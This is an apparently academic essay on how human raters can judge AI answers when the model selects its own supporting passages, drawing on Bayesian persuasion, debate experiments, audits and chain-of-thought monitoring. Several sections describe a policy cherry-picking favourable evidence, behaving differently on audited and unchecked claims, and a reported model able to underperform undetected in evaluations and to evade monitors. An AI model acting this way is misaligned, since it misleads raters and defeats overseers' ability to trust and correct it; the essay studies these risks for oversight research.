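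The other system is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searches the web and collects quotations as references for its answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked contractors to rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well they supported each claim, and compare two answers. The researchers did not require independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. The procedure did not show the contractors what the model had read but not quoted, or tell them afterwards whether an answer was true. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence.

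One reply is that anyone can inspect the model's browsing. But the best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question, with up to 100 browsing actions for each, and kept one. The log of the winning session omits the other 63 sessions. A full log could run to 6,400 actions, too many to read in the ten minutes or so that contractors spent on a comparison. It would be more practical to give raters a short summary, such as the number of sessions and how many reached a different conclusion.

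A newer assistant can describe its search, but the description may be false. In the file-opening test from *The Compliance Gap*, none of the six models, all since superseded, followed the test's instruction under default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten sessions and took a shortcut each time. *The Compliance Gap* argues that no reader could detect this from the text, citing the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem limits a reader to the information that the text contains about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the text contains none.

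### One frequency, many rules

Suppose a rater has judged thousands of answers, and 88 percent of them came with a supportive passage. She knows that a passage supports a true claim 80 percent of the time and a false claim 30 percent of the time, but not how many passages the policy reads or what share of its claims are true. She can rule out random drawing, which would produce supportive passages only 80 percent of the time even if every claim were true. But she can't tell how many passages the policy reads, because each row of this table gives the same 88 percent.

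| Passages the policy reads before showing the best | Share of its claims that are true | Belief after a supportive passage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | approve |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | approve |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.58 | approve |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | reject |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | reject |

The rater has one equation with two unknowns. Judging another ten thousand answers would make her estimate of 88 percent more precise, but she still could not work out which row describes the policy. In the last row, the policy supports nearly nine answers in ten even though none of its claims are true.

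A rater can quickly tell the rows apart using verified outcomes. If she learns whether ten answers with supportive passages are true, she should find about nine true under best-of-2 and three or four under best-of-5. If she has to choose between those two rules and picks best-of-2 when seven or more are true, she will be wrong at most about 2 percent of the time.

She could also manage without outcomes if she knew the base rate, the share of the policy's claims that are true. If that share is 30 percent, only best-of-5 fits. She doesn't need the table to decide, because answers that are both true and supported can't make up more than 30 percent of the total. Whatever rule the policy follows, at most 0.30/0.88 = 34 percent of the supported answers are true, so she should reject. This is a good reply where someone has measured the base rate. However, a policy like GopherCite writes the claims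 as well as choosing the passages, so the share of true claims depends on the policy and can change with training.

Developers who learn from approvals face a similar problem. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model an evaluator who values certain features of an AI's behaviour and rates the behaviour she believes she is seeing. Suppose she values a true claim and a quotation that supports it, and always believes that an answer has both or neither. Developers can infer from her approvals how much she values the two together, but not how much she would value a false claim with a supporting quotation.

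Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined. It can persist even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes about every answer, and it disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Under their proposal, the developer would take on some of the rater's work. A developer who knew that raters took selected passages for random ones could interpret their approval as applying to the answer they thought they were seeing. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model such beliefs precisely and look for approximate models that would still give the right result.

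### Why an audit may measure the wrong rule

Auditing the AI on claims with known answers supplies the missing outcomes. The objection to audits is that the selection rule they measure may differ from the rule the AI used to choose evidence for the answer a rater is judging.

#### Rules that vary with the question

Nakano and colleagues wrote questions about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version (for example, "Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). They found suggestive evidence that the affirming versions drew inaccurate answers more often, but caution that the experiment was too small for firm conclusions. *The Compliance Gap* reports much larger differences between tasks. Models followed the required procedure 97 percent of the time when asked to keep an audit trail, but never when asked to read files one by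 one.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose a policy shows a randomly drawn passage on 95 percent of questions and the best of five on the rest. An audit of all the questions together gives a likelihood ratio of 2.48, above the 2.33 the rater needs, so she approves every answer with a supportive passage. But on the best-of-five questions, only 34 percent of the answers she approves are true.

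Auditing each type of question separately solves this if the auditors can tell in advance which differences matter. They would probably separate medicine from history, but they might not think to separate two wordings of the same question.

#### Rules that change during training

In RLHF, the rater's approvals change the rule she is trying to learn. Menick and colleagues collected ratings of their best current models, trained new models on those ratings, and collected ratings of the new models. They did this four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that needed longer answers.

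Suppose the policy starts by drawing passages at random. A rater who checks outcomes learns that 53 percent of the supported claims are true, and she approves them. Training then reinforces any tendency to search, and the next version of the policy draws two passages and shows the better one. Now only 45 percent of the supported claims are true, and she should reject them.

She might notice that supportive passages have risen from 45 to about 65 in every 100 answers. But she would see the same rise if the policy still drew passages at random and had learned to make true claims 69 percent of the time, and she would be right to approve of such a large improvement.

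The best reply is that the developer can audit each new version before raters see it. Developers also limit how much training changes a policy. Menick and colleagues, for example, penalized GopherCite for departing from the model it started from. Such a penalty slows changes in the selection rule but doesn't control their direction.

Small changes also take the most data to detect. Best-of-2 produces a supportive passage for 51 percent of false claims, not far above the 43 percent cutoff. An auditor would need about 230 false claims for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the policy had crossed the cutoff, compared with 20 for best-of-5.

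#### Claims that nobody can check

Auditors need claims with known answers, but raters most need help with claims that lack them. Training on approval could make a policy treat the two kinds of claim differently. If raters can easily check dates but not a drug's long-term effects, a misleading quotation loses approval when it is about a date and wins approval when it is about those effects. The policy would then learn to select evidence fairly when the claim is about a date, and to select passages that favour its answer when the claim is about drug effects. An audit would mostly sample claims like those about dates, where the policy selects fairly.

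GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, suggest how large the gap can be between answers that raters find supported and answers that are true. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59 percent of them both plausible and supported. Raters who saw the same answers with a list of correct answers instead of the quotations judged 22 percent truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

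Menick and colleagues explain that a true answer is hard to support here because there may be no page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. The raters' comments suggest they knew that claims like "Red Bull gives you wings" weren't literally true, so part of the gap comes from how they understood the word "supported". Still, Menick and colleagues could measure the gap only because TruthfulQA comes with an answer key.

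A defender of audits can reply that an auditor may know more than a rater. Developers can give raters claims that experts have settled but that the raters lack the time or knowledge to check. They can also use predictions, which nobody can check until later. If the policy has learned to exploit the limits of its raters, it should do so on these claims too. Lang and Forré cite a similar experiment, in which language models led evaluators with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers and programs.

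This reply depends on the guarantee that Zhang and Li require of their certifier, because the policy must treat audit claims the same as other claims. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the September release of GPT-6 Astra, gives some reason to doubt that this can be guaranteed. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This shows only that Astra has the ability, and OpenAI's tests of its general conduct found it better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

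### Reading the policy's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a policy's chain of thought reliably recorded that four of the five passages it read were unfavourable, the rater would know the full result of the search even though the display showed only one passage. She would no longer need to know the selection rule, and her belief would fall to 0.008.

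The record would have to be quite reliable. Suppose a best-of-5 policy shows a supportive passage, and its reasoning mentions any unfavourable passages it left out with some fixed probability. If the reasoning mentions none, that is evidence that all five passages were supportive. By Bayes' rule, the rater should then approve only if the probability of a mention is at least about 75 percent. She can't learn that probability from the reasoning she reads, because she would see no mention of unfavourable passages both when there were none and when the policy failed to mention them. This is the same problem she had with the passages, and she again needs outside information to solve it.

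Evidence on how much these records reveal has become less encouraging. An earlier OpenAI study, as summarized by Winsome Marketing, used 13 evaluations to test how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It found leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

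Astra then did worse than earlier models on monitorability, which its system card, the technical report OpenAI published with it, treats as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains evidence of its misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI reporting a decrease on its standard tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a direct comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Astra did significantly worse at most output lengths. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports a score of 60.9 percent on that measure, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

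OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This last point is less reassuring for raters, because picking the most favourable of five passages is probably such a task. But the tests concern misconduct such as sabotage. A policy that quotes the best passage it found may have nothing to conceal, and its reasoning might routinely mention the others.

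Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

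OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. The obvious candidate is interpretability research, which studies the network's internal states. Lang and Forré discuss one of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, which translates those states into interpretable features. Suppose researchers found a feature that was active whenever a policy passed over an unfavourable passage. They could test it against logs of the policy's searches without knowing which claims were true, and then use it on claims that nobody can check. This would get around the main weakness of audits. The rater would still have to know how often passages support true and false claims in that field, which she can't learn by inspecting the policy.

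### The complaint from political science

Political scientists have a related dispute about whether persuasion models with commitment describe real persuasion. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, compares five reasons why a rational person might listen to someone openly trying to influence her. The message may be costly to fake, the two sides may share interests, she may be able to verify what she hears, the speaker may care about his reputation, or he may have committed to a strategy. Little also asks which of these fit research on election campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

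Little finds that commitment fits few of the cases. Candidates under pressure to win can hardly commit to not exaggerating, and the evidence that lobbyists persuade politicians draws on other explanations. He finds commitment plausible for the long-run strategy of a media outlet, whose managers set general guidance and leave individual stories to others. He also doubts that these models have produced a clear and widely useful insight, although theorists now use them very often.

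Little also gives the replies, one of which is that the results still partly hold if the sender sometimes breaks his commitment. Suppose the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example ignores his rule one time in ten and flags the defendant regardless of guilt. He can make up for this by committing to flag 36.5 percent of innocent defendants instead of 42.9 percent. He then still flags 42.9 percent of them overall, and the judge convicts as before. This works only if the judge knows how often he breaks the rule.

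Another reply is that repeated interaction can replace commitment if the receiver gets some feedback about the sender's past behaviour. In GopherCite's screening tasks, raters learned whether their judgments matched the researchers', but they didn't get a record of which approved answers had turned out to be true.

The comparison with media outlets supports the optimists most, since a policy with frozen weights also applies one standing rule to thousands of cases. But Little notes that partisan media seem to shift their audiences' beliefs on average and over long periods, which can't happen if the audience has correct priors and allows correctly for the slant. He cites direct evidence that heavy viewers of Fox News don't fully adjust for its bias. Those viewers have years of experience with a stable source, while raters usually have much less experience with a much less stable one.

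## The view that raters need not know the selection

If raters cannot learn the selection rule, a developer can look for procedures that work without it. The rater might assume the least favourable rule she thinks possible. Someone other than the policy might choose the passages, or an opponent might respond to them. A designer could pick passages that give the right impression even to a reader who takes them at face value, and a developer could correct approvals before training on them. None of these requires the rater to work out a likelihood ratio, but each has a drawback or requires someone else to know more.

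### Acting on the worst plausible rule

Suppose the rater knows that the policy either draws its passage at random or shows the best of five, but doesn't know the probability of each. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities ambiguity. A standard cautious response is the maxmin rule, under which the rater chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff across the possible selection methods is highest. After a supportive passage, her belief is 0.533 under random drawing and 0.340 under best-of-5, so approving is worth 0.07 or −0.32. Rejecting is worth 0 either way. She therefore never approves based on a single passage, just like the rater who treats every supportive passage as the best of several.

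She loses 0.03 per claim by being cautious if the policy was drawing at random, but some other raters lose nothing. Suppose another rater starts at 0.7 and knows only that the policy shows the most favourable of some number of passages. Whatever that number is, a supportive passage leaves her at 0.7 or more and an unsupportive one leaves her at 0.4 or less. The best decisions are therefore the same under every candidate rule, so she loses nothing by not knowing which is in use.

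Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) object in *Ambiguous Persuasion* that a sender can exploit maxmin raters. In their example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug, which certainly works but costs more than a generic that may not work. Suppose the generic is ineffective with probability 0.3, and the physician switches to the brand-name drug when that probability reaches 0.5. A physician who knew how the company's studies worked would switch at most 60 percent of the time, by the same arithmetic that limits the prosecutor.

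The company can do better with a test that has two possible results if it leaves open which result means that the generic works. Whichever result the physician sees, it proves that the generic works under one reading and that it doesn't under the other. She updates separately on each reading and is left with two probabilities that the generic works, 0 and 1. The brand-name drug has the better worst case, so she always prescribes it. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that this strategy succeeds whenever the sender's favourite action is also the receiver's safest, meaning the one with the highest worst-case payoff.

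In the running example, ambiguity doesn't help the policy because the rater's safest action is to reject the answer. But a developer could instead let an answer pass unless the rater flags it. Suppose she gets 0 for letting it pass, gains 1 for flagging a false claim and loses 1 for flagging a true one. Without evidence, she could earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per claim by flagging everything, so that is her no-information floor. After a supportive passage, flagging is worth −0.07 under random drawing and 0.32 under best-of-5. The worst case is negative, so she lets the answer pass. If the policy is using best-of-5, she passes 88 percent of its answers and earns only 0.12 per claim. This is less than she would earn without any evidence, so the floor does not protect a rater who updates in this way.

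Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, argues that the sender gains only because the receiver changes her mind. Before she sees a passage, the flagging rater can compare whole plans. Flagging everything earns 0.4 under both selection rules. Flagging only the answers with unsupportive passages earns 0.43 under random drawing but 0.12 under best-of-5. Under the maxmin rule, she therefore plans to flag everything, and she prefers to let an answer pass only after she has seen a supportive passage.

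Cheng proves that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if the receiver keeps to her original plan and the sender also judges by the worst case. The proof uses the minimax theorem to show that the receiver's best plan against the worst case is also a best response to some single rule in the set. The sender could have done at least as well by openly committing to that rule, so the approval ceiling applies. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng 2025) extends the result to players who are also unsure of the prior, for two states and two actions, which covers a rater judging whether a claim is true.

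Training a policy on average approval doesn't optimize it for the worst case, and Cheng shows that a less cautious sender can sometimes gain even against a receiver who keeps to her plan. He shows this with a three-action example. In his main example, which has two actions, such a sender still gains nothing.

*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) defends the original result by giving the receiver a larger set of initial beliefs, called rectangular. Roughly, this set includes every combination of the beliefs that different messages could leave her with. A receiver with such beliefs would also have chosen the exploited plan in advance. But the flagging rater has a reason to reject some of these combinations. She knows that only 30 percent of claims are true, whereas if supportive passages appeared 88 percent of the time and each justified a belief of 0.533, nearly half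 of all claims would be true.

The practical lesson for developers is to have raters settle on a decision rule before they see any evidence. Written instructions can set this rule, for example that a single supportive quotation is never enough to pass an answer.

### Taking the choice away from the policy

A developer can also constrain the selection so that the rater knows how it was made. Software outside the policy could draw the passages at random or display all of them. Or a second AI system, rewarded when the rater rejects the claim, could search the same source for passages against it. The table compares these arrangements for a source with five passages. A rater who always knew whether the claim was true would earn 0.30 per claim.

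| What the rater sees | When she approves | Average payoff per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One passage drawn at random | It supports the claim | 0.03 |
| Two passages drawn at random | Both support it | 0.13 |
| The policy's best passage and one from an opponent | The opponent has nothing to show | 0.10 |
| The policy's best passage and up to two from an opponent | The opponent shows at most one | 0.20 |
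| All five passages | Four or five support it | 0.20 |

Showing everything gives the rater the same 0.20 as unravelling, but she no longer has to draw the right conclusion from what is missing. However, reading everything soon takes too long if the report is long. Reading a random draw takes little time, but the passages are often irrelevant to the claim. If only one passage in ten were relevant, a single random passage would be worth 0.003 instead of 0.03.

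The opponent helps the rater when it has no passage to show, because all five passages then support the claim. This happens with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328 if the claim is true and 0.3⁵ = 0.002 if it is false, so approving only in this case earns 0.3 × 0.328 − 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.10. In 78 of 100 exchanges, however, the rater sees one passage on each side. Her belief then moves only from 0.3 to 0.26, and she would learn more from two random passages.

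Letting the opponent show a second passage doubles the value of the exchange, because the rater can then distinguish a claim with one unfavourable passage from a claim with several. Opponents also do better than random selection when the important evidence is rare. If one line among 500 refutes the claim, two random passages have a 1 in 250 chance of including it, while a competent opponent should find it nearly every time.

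The rater still has to know that the opponent searched all five passages. An opponent that never searched is also silent, and a rater who took its silence to mean that there was no unfavourable passage would again be judging best-of-5 passages, at a loss of 0.28 per claim. With a single opposing passage, she should approve on silence only if she is at least about 75 percent sure that the opponent searched all five. A developer can log which passages the opponent opened, but the log won't show whether it recognised an unfavourable one. This is a particular worry if the opponent is a copy of the policy and has the same blind spots.

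These procedures also don't specify who chooses the source. If the policy picked a report for its slant, a random passage from that report isn't a random sample of the evidence. The developer would have to take that choice away from the policy as well, perhaps by fixing the collection of documents in advance.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes further by not counting the model's choice of evidence towards acceptance. The human accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Suppose true claims always pass, and false ones pass each of two checks at most half the time, whatever the result of the other. A claim that passes both is then true with probability at least 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.63, so the rater can approve it. Someone has to establish those limits for each application, along with how often people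 carry out a check incorrectly. Developers would face some of the same difficulties as in auditing a policy, although a check may be easier to study because training doesn't change it.

#### What happens when people judge opposing AI advisers

Researchers have tested the effect of opposition on human judges by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran both with 68 people judging factual claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers, all versions of GPT-4o, received reference sources and cited them in their arguments. The researchers ran 448 three-round sessions of each protocol, and the judges could ask questions during the rounds.

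Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The consultancy average combines two large effects that cancel out. Accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the adviser argued for the correct answer and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer and met an adviser arguing against it kept that answer only about half the time.

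Judges were also overconfident after consultancy. Their Brier score, which measures the squared error of stated probabilities, was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. After debate, it was 0.231. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, at 71.1 percent against 55.9 percent for consultancy. Sceptics improved under both protocols, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

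The experiment resembles the rater's problem fairly closely, since each adviser selects evidence for its side. But it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because a second adviser can also expose bad reasoning or make the judge more cautious, and either could explain part of the gain.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 percent.

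Even so, judges choosing between two answers after a debate were wrong more than 40% of the time. The debaters also had no source text that the judges lacked, so these experiments test opposing arguments more than opposing selections of passages. Carro and colleagues report that earlier research favours debate most clearly when the debaters have a text the judges can't see. In one such experiment in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors under consultancy occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Without a hidden text, debate has not consistently done better than letting judges answer unaided.

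It is uncertain how much of these gains would remain with more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, in which a weaker system tries to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in playing strength, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

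### Choosing passages for readers who take them at face value

A designer can use selection to inform a naive reader rather than protect her from it. Guo and Spiess study this with their fact-highlighting algorithms. The reader estimates the facts that the algorithm leaves out, and the designer wants her estimates to be as accurate as possible. The designer must choose whether to write the selection rule for a sophisticated reader, who knows the rule, or for a naive one.

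A selection rule designed for a sophisticated reader can work very badly for a naive one. Suppose a case consists of two numbers, the first 0 or 1 and the second 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm may show only one of them. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A reader who knows the rule can always work out the hidden number. If she sees that the first number is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0.

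A naive reader who sees the first number guesses the average, 4.5, for the second, and her squared error is 20.25. When she sees the second, she guesses 0.5 for the first, and her squared error is 0.25. Her average error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed her the second number. Replacing the 9 with larger and larger odd numbers increases the gap without limit. Guo and Spiess call this extra error the "price of complexity".

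The price of simplicity is the accuracy that a sophisticated reader loses when the designer writes the rule for a naive one. This loss can also be arbitrarily large. But the sophisticated reader still does at least as well as the naive reader under the same rule, so a designer who doesn't know which type she faces has a reason to write for the naive one.

Another reason is computational. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard, even if every fact is a yes or a no and the algorithm shows only one. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a manageable time. The problem is hard because the choice of fact signals which group a case belongs to, and finding the best groups is a clustering problem already known to be NP-hard.

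For a naive reader, the algorithm can take each case separately, try every permitted set of facts and choose the one that leads her closest to the truth. With 43 facts and at most three shown, each case has 13,288 possible sets. When more facts can be shown, Guo and Spiess use a greedy method, which adds whichever fact helps most at each step.

They test these methods on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. A simulated naive reader sees some of a home's features and estimates the rest, along with its market value, which the algorithm knows but may not reveal. They scale the error so that showing no features gives an error of 1.

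| Features shown to the naive reader | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten for every home | 0.385 |
| Ten chosen for each home by the greedy method | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 |

Showing ten well-chosen features thus led to a smaller error than showing all of them. Some features of a home suggest a misleading price, and the algorithm can leave those out because it has access to the correct price. When Guo and Spiess removed the limit on the number of features and had the algorithm stop once adding another would increase the error, it typically stopped at 25, and the error fell to 0.132.

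Guo and Spiess also simulated readers who used a statistical model of the housing data to allow for the selection. When shown one feature, these readers made smaller errors than naive readers on artificial homes generated from the model (0.339 against 0.417), but slightly larger errors on real homes (0.439 against 0.392). Guo and Spiess attribute the result on real homes to the model's imperfect fit. A rater who knows the selection rule but has a poor model of the sources could have the same problem.

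All of these results assume an aligned designer, who wants the reader to reach the truth. The running example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an algorithm is given the truth value of each claim. It shows a supportive passage for a true claim and an unsupportive one for a false claim, whenever the five passages include one. A naive rater would then earn 0.298 per claim, almost the maximum of 0.30. Under a best-of-5 policy, she would lose 0.28 per claim. Both policies choose from the same five passages, and she cannot tell from her screen which policy chose the one she sees.

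Guo and Spiess leave to future research the case where designer and reader have different preferences, though they suggest that highlighting real facts may still work reasonably well when those preferences partly conflict. In AI oversight, the raters' approvals are supposed to produce alignment, so a developer can't assume the AI is already aligned. The developer could have a separate system with a different reward select the evidence, but that system would also need training and checking.

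### Correcting approvals after the fact

The developer can also correct for the rater's mistakes before using her approvals, without changing how the policy selects evidence or how she interprets it. Lang and Forré begin with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. Under Lang and Forré's proposal, the developer would treat that reward as approval of grasping, not of the hand's actual position.

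In this model, the evaluator scores a behaviour by multiplying the strength she *believes* each feature has by how much she values that feature, then adding up the results. The behaviour's true worth, by her values, is the same sum with the *actual* strengths. The developer infers her values from her scores and a model of her beliefs, then applies those values to what the AI really did.

Suppose a rater gives up to 8 points for how much of the source supports the claim and 2 points for a clear quotation. She assumes that every supportive quotation is typical of its source, so she gives 10 points to a clear one and 8 to a garbled one. A developer who knows she assumes this can recover the 8 and the 2 from her scores. If the search log shows that only one passage in five supported the claim, the clear answer should get 0.2 × 8 + 2 = 3.6 points, and the developer trains the policy on 3.6 instead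 of 10. The policy then gains little by searching for an unrepresentative passage.

The correction goes wrong if the developer misjudges the rater's beliefs. Suppose the rater is warier than the developer thinks and assumes that only half the source agrees with a supportive quotation. She now gives 6 points to the clear quotation and 4 to the garbled one. The developer, still treating her as naive, concludes that support is worth only 4 points to her. Because the developer has corrected for a mistake the rater didn't make, training would give too little weight to support in the source.

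Lang and Forré's main results assume that the developer knows everything about how the evaluator arrives at her scores except her values. Their approximate substitute for this knowledge is a covering model, which must be flexible enough to represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows. The developer can use the covering model in place of the true one if a linear translation of it yields the evaluator's features and beliefs, and if it leaves no ambiguity about her values. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing the proposal to future research.

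Their method also requires the developer to know the actual strength of each feature. A search log and some labelling might be enough to measure support in the source. But if the feature is the truth of a claim that nobody can check, the developer knows no more than the rater, unless the developer can learn it from the AI's internal representations.

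## Raters who are uncertain about the selection but right on average

A rater who cannot find out which selection rule a policy follows may still know how likely each rule is. If her probabilities are correct, not knowing the rule does not by itself invalidate the approval ceiling or the no-information floor, but both bounds then hold only on average over the rules she might be facing. This protects her less than knowing the rule would.

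### How sure she has to be

Suppose the policy either draws its one passage at random or shows the best of five, and the rater gives random drawing a probability of q. If she approves whenever she sees a supportive passage, she earns 0.03 per claim under random drawing. Under best-of-5 she approves nearly every true claim and most false ones, and earns 0.2999 − 0.5824 = −0.2824. Approving pays on average if

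0.03 × q ≥ 0.2824 × (1 − q),

which means q must be at least 0.2824 / 0.3124 = 0.904. She should approve only if she is at least 90.4 percent sure that the draw was random.

That figure applies to her confidence before she sees the passage. Supportive passages are about twice as common under best-of-5, so seeing one lowers a confidence of 90.4 percent to about 83 percent.

The required confidence depends on how hard the policy searches when it doesn't draw at random.

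| Alternative to random drawing | Loss per claim if she approves supportive passages | Confidence in random drawing she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.07 | 69.7% |
| Best of 3 | 0.16 | 84.4% |
| Best of 5 | 0.28 | 90.4% |
| Best of an unlimited number | 0.40 | 93.0% |

The last row shows the worst case, where the policy always finds a supportive passage and the rater approves everything. A rater who is 93 percent sure the passage was drawn at random can therefore approve without knowing how many passages the policy would read if the draw were not random.

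A rater with a prior of 0.4 needs a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to approve, and whether she gets it depends on how many passages she thinks the policy might read. If she thinks any number from one to five is equally likely, her average chance of seeing a supportive passage is 0.950 for a true claim and 0.612 for a false one. The ratio is 1.55, so she approves. If she considers six equally likely as well, the ratio falls to 1.46 and she rejects.

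Her odds also have to be right for true and false claims separately. Suppose the policy uses best-of-5 on 8 percent of claims and draws at random on the rest. If its choice of rule doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, the original rater, who starts at 0.3, gains 0.005 per claim by approving supportive passages. If it uses best-of-5 only on false claims, she loses 0.013 per claim, although the overall share is still 8 percent.

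### What the average hides

The bounds still hold if a rater assigns the correct probability to each candidate selection rule, because those probabilities combine the rules into a single signal structure, and her beliefs under that structure satisfy Bayes plausibility. A rater who is correctly 95 percent sure that the passages were drawn at random approves 47 percent of claims on average, below the ceiling of 60 percent, and earns 0.014 per claim, above her floor of 0.

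Under best-of-5, however, she approves 88 percent of claims and loses 0.28 per claim. If 100 such raters each judge a different policy, 95 of them gain 0.03 per claim and five lose 0.28. A developer who oversees all 100 policies has a net gain despite those five raters' losses.

She can limit the damage by continuing to update. If nine of the policy's first ten claims come with supportive passages, her confidence that the passages are drawn at random should fall from 95 percent to about 17 percent, and she should stop approving. She can do this only because she knows the base rate of 30 percent.

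Uncertainty also lowers a rater's average earnings when the bounds hold. A rater who knew which rule was in use would approve under random drawing, reject under best-of-5 and earn 0.03q on average. Not knowing the rule reduces this by at most 0.027 per claim in this example, and the loss is largest when she is exactly 90.4 percent sure.

Knowing the selection rule can help more when one possible rule favors better passages and another favors worse ones. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a random observation is equivalent to drawing two, tossing a coin, and showing either the higher or the lower without saying which. In the running example, the rater would earn 0.03 from this procedure, as she does from any random passage. If she were told which way the coin fell, she would reject every time she saw the better passage, earning nothing, and would earn 0.13 when she saw the worse one.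 Her average from the same passages would be 0.064, more than twice as much.

### A hidden number of experiments

Economists have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the sender chooses its evidence strategically and only the sender knows how much it can collect. In Arieli and Stewart's model, chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, with at least one guaranteed. The sender designs them, sees the results and discloses whichever it likes. The receiver knows how likely each number of experiments is, but sees only the experiments and results the sender discloses.

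Their main example is a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The buyer gains 1 from adopting a high-quality product and loses 3 from adopting a low-quality one, so she adopts if she believes the probability of high quality is at least 3/4. The seller wants her to adopt regardless of quality. The ceiling on the probability that she adopts is therefore 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. A seller with full commitment reaches it with a test that passes every high-quality product and a third of low-quality ones.

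Now suppose the seller can always run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. If it repeated the one-in-three test and showed a pass whenever it had one, low-quality products would pass too often and the buyer would stop adopting. The seller instead uses a stricter test, which passes only one low-quality product in five. A single pass, read as if it were the only test, would justify a belief of 0.833. But the seller may have tried several times, and the chance that a low-quality product fails every test is

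(1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.8²) + (1/8 × 0.8³) + … = 2/3.

One in three low-quality products therefore ends up with a pass to show, the same share as under commitment. The buyer allows for possible repetitions, puts the probability of high quality at 0.75 and adopts, so the seller reaches the ceiling without commitment.

| Tests the seller can run | Probability | Low-quality products with a pass to show | Products adopted | Buyer's average payoff |
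|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 36% | 68% | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 49% | 74% | −0.23 |
| 4 or more | 0.125 | 66% | 83% | −0.49 |
| Average | | 33% | 67% | 0.00 |

Sellers who can run two or more tests exceed the ceiling of two-thirds and leave the buyer below her floor of 0. Sellers with one test offset this, so on average the seller gets exactly two-thirds and the buyer gets exactly 0. No equilibrium of the model gives the seller a higher average, because the buyer's beliefs must still average to her prior.

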